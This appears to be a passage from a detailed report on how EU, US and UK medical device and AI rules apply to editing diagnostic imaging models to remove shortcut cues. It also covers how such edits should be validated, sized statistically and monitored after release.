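Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, software that informs a diagnosis generally needs a certificate from a notified body, and the manufacturer must support its claims with a clinical evaluation. The manufacturer must tell the notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices. If the notified body has certified a device's technical documentation individually, as it does for the riskiest devices, the manufacturer also needs approval for changes that could affect safety or performance.

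The EU's 2024 AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, including AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Providers will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, test on data that represent the intended patients and setting, and monitor the system after release.

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the legal requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's intended purpose. A provider can therefore avoid a new assessment by planning changes in advance, much as in the United States.

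These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by a year to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will limit the AI Act's duties because another product law already gives equivalent protection. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would go further and make the medical device rules the primary framework.

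The Omnibus also clarifies that if a company has sold at least one unit of a system before the duties begin, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting them unless it significantly changes the design. This exemption could discourage repairs, because a company that removes a shortcut from an old model may have to meet every requirement if regulators consider the edit significant.

Some fairness tests need sensitive data, for example to check whether an edit changed the results for patients of different ethnic origins. The European Union allows providers to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

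The United Kingdom has its own device law and regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). In 2023 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published principles for change control plans. Rules for models that write whole reports are less settled. The FDA (2026) opened a consultation on generative AI devices in August. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported in *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* that in October both agencies were still developing their approaches.

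### Three ways an edit can reach patients

Regulators have not addressed internal edits in the texts described here, so applying these rules to such edits requires interpretation. How the rules apply depends mostly on whether the device is already on the market.

#### Editing the weights before clearance

If a developer edits the weights before applying for clearance, the edit is part of development, and the rules on changing an authorised model do not apply. The FDA or the notified body assesses the finished model, and the developer does not have to prove that it is better than the unedited one.

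The main risk is using the same images for the edit and the test. The FDA defines training data as the data used to build a model, including its weights, connections and components. Images used to estimate a shortcut direction fit this definition, even if the developer never trained the diagnostic model on them. Images used to choose the layer or penalty strength are tuning data, which must also stay separate from the test data. A developer who finds a shortcut by studying errors on the test set therefore needs a new test set.

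#### Editing the weights after clearance

An edit to a cleared model will usually need a new 510(k) unless an authorised plan covers it. The edit is meant to change some patients' diagnoses, so a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that the change could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

An edit could fit into a change control plan. The FDA suggests that manufacturers state which parts of a model they will modify, and its examples include "only a certain set of coefficients" and the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. A penalty along a shortcut direction changes both. The plan could name the cue, the layer, the source of the images, the method for estimating the direction and the results the new version must achieve. A plan to remove any shortcut the manufacturer discovers later would probably be too vague.

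This makes such plans less useful. A company that knows about a shortcut when it applies for clearance should normally remove it then. A plan is more useful for a type of problem that the company can predict without knowing the details, such as the signature of a scanner not yet on sale. A shortcut that nobody suspected will probably require a new submission.

A plan also has to keep the device within its intended use, and the changes should maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. If removing a chest drain's influence lowers average accuracy, the manufacturer would have to use results for each group to explain why the edit is still an improvement.

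In the EU, the manufacturer would have to tell its notified body about any edit that counts as a substantial change, and for some devices it would need approval first. From August 2028, it would also have to decide whether the edit is a substantial modification under the AI Act. An unplanned edit that changes accuracy or robustness could well be one, since the Act has requirements for both.

#### Adding a correction layer

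A projection can run as an extra step that leaves the original weights unchanged. This makes little legal difference in the United States, because the 510(k) rule depends on the effect of a change. The model would produce different diagnoses from the same images, so the manufacturer should treat the added step like a change to the weights.

The FDA lists normalising a model's input data among the changes that may be suitable for a plan. Standardising the brightness of radiographs before they enter the model is a change of this kind. It is less clear whether a projection inside the network would qualify, because it changes activations instead of inputs. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers justify any changes they make to a model's architecture during retraining, such as changing the number of layers, and a careful manufacturer would justify a projection in the same way.

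If each hospital's version corrects for scanners by subtracting that hospital's own average, the same product behaves differently in different hospitals. The FDA calls this a local adaptation and recommends that the plan explain which local conditions justify it. If the software updates the average automatically, the plan should also state this, and the FDA suggests limiting how far such changes can go.

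A hospital that adds a projection layer to a model it has bought might become legally responsible for the whole device, even if the layer takes only a few lines of code. Under the Medical Device Regulation, anyone who modifies a device on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The AI Act has a similar rule for substantial modifications. In most cases it would be more practical to report the shortcut to the manufacturer.

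### Freezing the model before the final test

Neither American nor European law prescribes tests for an edit that removes a shortcut feature. Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025) give a good example of how to plan such tests in *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, the protocol for a system that grades prostate cancer on biopsy slides. The protocol addresses confounding between scanners, laboratories and diagnoses before the final test begins, though it does not involve an internal edit.

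The researchers divide their data in advance. They develop the system on one collection of slides and check each version on a separate tuning collection from other laboratories and scanners. When further changes no longer help, they freeze the design, including every cut-off. They run the system on the validation slides only after this freeze, and make no adjustments afterwards. A developer who wants to remove a shortcut should do so before freezing the design.

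The validation slides come from patients who contributed nothing to development, and the protocol sorts them into three categories:

| Category | Scanner used in development | Laboratory used in development |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Yes | Yes |
| Partly external | Yes | No |
| Fully external | No | No |

A drop between the internal and partly external slides suggests an effect of the laboratory or its patients, since the scanners are not new. A further drop on the fully external slides could come from the scanners, though the laboratories and patients differ there too. Rescanning the same slides on different scanners would isolate the scanner's effect.

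Pathologists are another source of confounding. Prostate grading is subjective, and Mulliqi and colleagues cite studies in which agreement between pathologists ranged from 0.30 to 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose laboratories A and B each have their own scanner and pathologists, and the system agrees with the local pathologists on 90% of slides at A and 80% at B. The difference could be due to B's scanner or to stricter grading by B's pathologists, and we cannot tell which from these figures.

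Mulliqi and colleagues therefore have one experienced pathologist regrade a representative sample of slides from every group. If agreement with this pathologist is about 90% at both laboratories, the original gap came mostly from local grading. If agreement is still 80% at laboratory B, the cause is more likely to be the scanner, the slide preparation or the patients. Developers could use the same approach for chest radiographs, where hospitals may also label diseases differently. Without this check, they might edit a model to remove a difference in images when the gap came from a difference in labels.

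The protocol allows the researchers to add validation slides from new sources after the freeze. If the final test revealed a shortcut, the slides that revealed it would become development data, and the developer could test the repaired model on the new slides.

The study is a limited template for clinical approval. The researchers tested the system on stored slides, without a pathologist using it, and plan a separate trial in clinical practice. They also acknowledge that most of the patients are white. An edited model that performs well in a retrospective test could still fail to help doctors, for instance if they had learned to allow for the old version's errors.

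### Results for each combination of disease and cue

A developer should report sensitivity separately for diseased patients with and without the cue, and specificity separately for healthy patients with and without it. Overall results can make a successful edit look like a failure. The table uses the thousand radiographs described earlier, on which the original model relied entirely on the chest drain. Suppose the edited model ignores drains and is right for 80% of patients in every group.

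| Group | Patients | Correct before the edit | Correct after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 450 | 450 | 360 |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| No collapsed lung, drain | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| No collapsed lung, no drain | 450 | 450 | 360 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 900 | 800 |

After the edit, sensitivity and specificity both fall from 90% to 80%. A reviewer who compared only these overall results would reject the edit, even though the edited model finds 40 of the 50 untreated collapsed lungs and the original finds none.

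Manufacturers often have to show that a new version is not much worse than the old one. In a non-inferiority test, they choose a margin in advance, which is the largest acceptable loss in performance. The new version passes if the confidence interval for the difference rules out a larger loss. In one of the FDA's hypothetical plans, a new version of a patient monitor must reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within such a margin of the original's.

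For a shortcut edit, the margin should apply to clean images, to show whether the edit has damaged the model's ability to recognise the disease. The choice of measure also matters. In the table, 450 of the 500 patients without a drain are healthy, and the original model reaches 90% accuracy by calling all 500 healthy. The edit lowers accuracy to 80% but raises the average of sensitivity and specificity from 50% to 80%. AUROC within this group would also show the improvement, and it does not depend on the cut-off.

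The developer also needs a minimum sensitivity for patients with the cue, which clinicians should set before seeing the results. A fall from 100% to 80% among patients with drains may be acceptable if doctors already know about their collapsed lungs, but not if the software is supposed to detect a lung that has collapsed again.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, so that small losses don't accumulate. Suppose a company makes three edits that each lower sensitivity by 2 points. With enough patients, each edit could pass a test that allows a 3-point drop from the previous version, but the final model's sensitivity would be 6 points lower than the original's.

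External validation should use the same four groups. The developer should also report how often the cue appears with the disease at each hospital, and include hospitals where the link is weak or reversed.

### How many patients the test needs

The smallest group usually determines the size of the study. To estimate a sensitivity *p* to within a distance *e* with 95% confidence, the developer needs about

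*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

diseased patients in that group. For a sensitivity of 85% and a distance of 5 percentage points, this gives

3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 196

If one diseased patient in ten lacks the cue, the developer has to collect about 1,960 diseased patients to get 196 without it. If 5% of the people who have a radiograph have the disease, the developer needs radiographs from about 39,200 people.

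| Goal | Diseased patients without the cue | All diseased patients, if one in ten lacks the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 85%, to within 10 points | 49 | 490 |
| 85%, to within 5 points | 196 | 1,960 |
| 85%, to within 3 points | 545 | 5,450 |
| 60%, to within 5 points | 369 | 3,690 |
| 85%, to within 5 points, as one of four groups | 319 | 3,190 |

The fourth row matters because sensitivity may be much lower in the group that the shortcut harmed, and estimates near 50% need more patients. The last row uses wider intervals so that we can be 95% confident in the results for all four groups at once. With groups of 25 patients, like those in the chest-drain experiment by Fel and colleagues, a sensitivity of 85% would have an interval of about 14 percentage points either way.

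The numbers refer to patients, not images, because several radiographs of one person provide less information than the same number from different people. The developer also needs enough healthy patients with the cue to measure false alarms. If one healthy patient in ten has a drain, the same calculation for a specificity of 85% again gives 1,960 patients.

Developers can reduce the work by searching hospital archives for the rare combinations instead of collecting patients in the order they arrive. This doesn't bias the sensitivity within a group if the search finds typical members of it. But an automatic drain detector could favour images that obviously have no drain, so people should check a random sample of the images it rejects. Developers also have to restore the groups' natural proportions before calculating results for all patients.

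#### Comparing two versions on the same images

A non-inferiority test can need fewer patients if both versions analyse the same images, because only the patients on whom they disagree affect the difference in sensitivity. If the two versions are in fact equally sensitive, the number of diseased patients needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *D* / *m*²

where *D* is the share of patients on whom the versions disagree and *m* is the margin. With disagreement on 6% of patients and a margin of 3 points, this gives about 520 diseased patients without the cue. Testing each version on different patients would take about 2,200 per version at a sensitivity of 85%.

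The type of edit affects this number. A projection that runs on every image may change many diagnoses on clean images, which raises *D*. A reactive projection changes a clean image's diagnosis only if its detector mistakenly responds to it, so *D* should be small. Some edits described earlier, such as plain projection on the endoscopy images, would fail regardless of the number of patients.

### Paired images with and without the cue

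Results for the four groups can't prove that a model ignores the cue, because the patients in the groups differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse. The developer also needs pairs of images that differ only in the cue, and should report how often the diagnosis changes and in which direction.

Developers can make these pairs with the methods described earlier, such as pasting in a marker, rescanning a slide or using an image generator. Chest drains are the hardest case because radiographs taken before and after insertion also differ in how far the lung has collapsed. If developers use a generator instead, radiologists should check that it has not changed the lung in the image.

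Every paired test also needs a control edit, such as pasting in a neutral object of the same size. The pairs should include diseased and healthy patients, and the test should use real examples of the cue that were not used to estimate its direction.

If no diagnosis changes in 300 pairs from different patients, the upper 95% limit for the true rate of change is about 1%. The developer should also report changes in the score, because a large change that doesn't cross the cut-off at one hospital could change the diagnosis at another with a different cut-off. Checking whether a detector can still find the cue in the activations is no substitute, because it measures whether the model encodes the cue rather than whether the model relies on it.

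Paired tests and group results detect different failures. If a model ignores a laterality marker but recognises the hospital by another cue, the paired test for the marker will show no problem, but sensitivity could still be poor for patients whose hospital the model associates with the wrong diagnosis.

### Monitoring after release

An edit removes a known cue under known conditions, and those conditions change when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts using a different drain. The FDA recommends that a change control plan cover how the manufacturer will monitor safety and performance, including in subgroups of patients, and how it will respond to unexpected problems. In the EU, the Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans under the AI Act by 2 September 2027.

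Some checks don't require confirmed diagnoses. A hospital can track how often the model reports disease in images with and without the cue, and on each scanner. For a reactive projection, it can also track how often the correction runs. A sudden change on the day a new scanner arrives would justify an investigation, but the cause could be a change in the patients sent to that scanner.

Measuring sensitivity takes much longer because doctors first have to confirm who has the disease. A hospital that sees ten untreated collapsed lungs a month would need almost 20 months to collect the 196 in the calculation above. Several hospitals could pool their results, but the model's errors would still affect patients in the meantime. Monitoring therefore can't replace testing the model on the rare groups before release.

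The FDA also suggests considering a way to return devices to an earlier version. For an edited model, going back would restore the shortcut, so the manufacturer should decide in advance whether the old version is safe enough to use again or whether hospitals should switch the software off until a better repair is ready.
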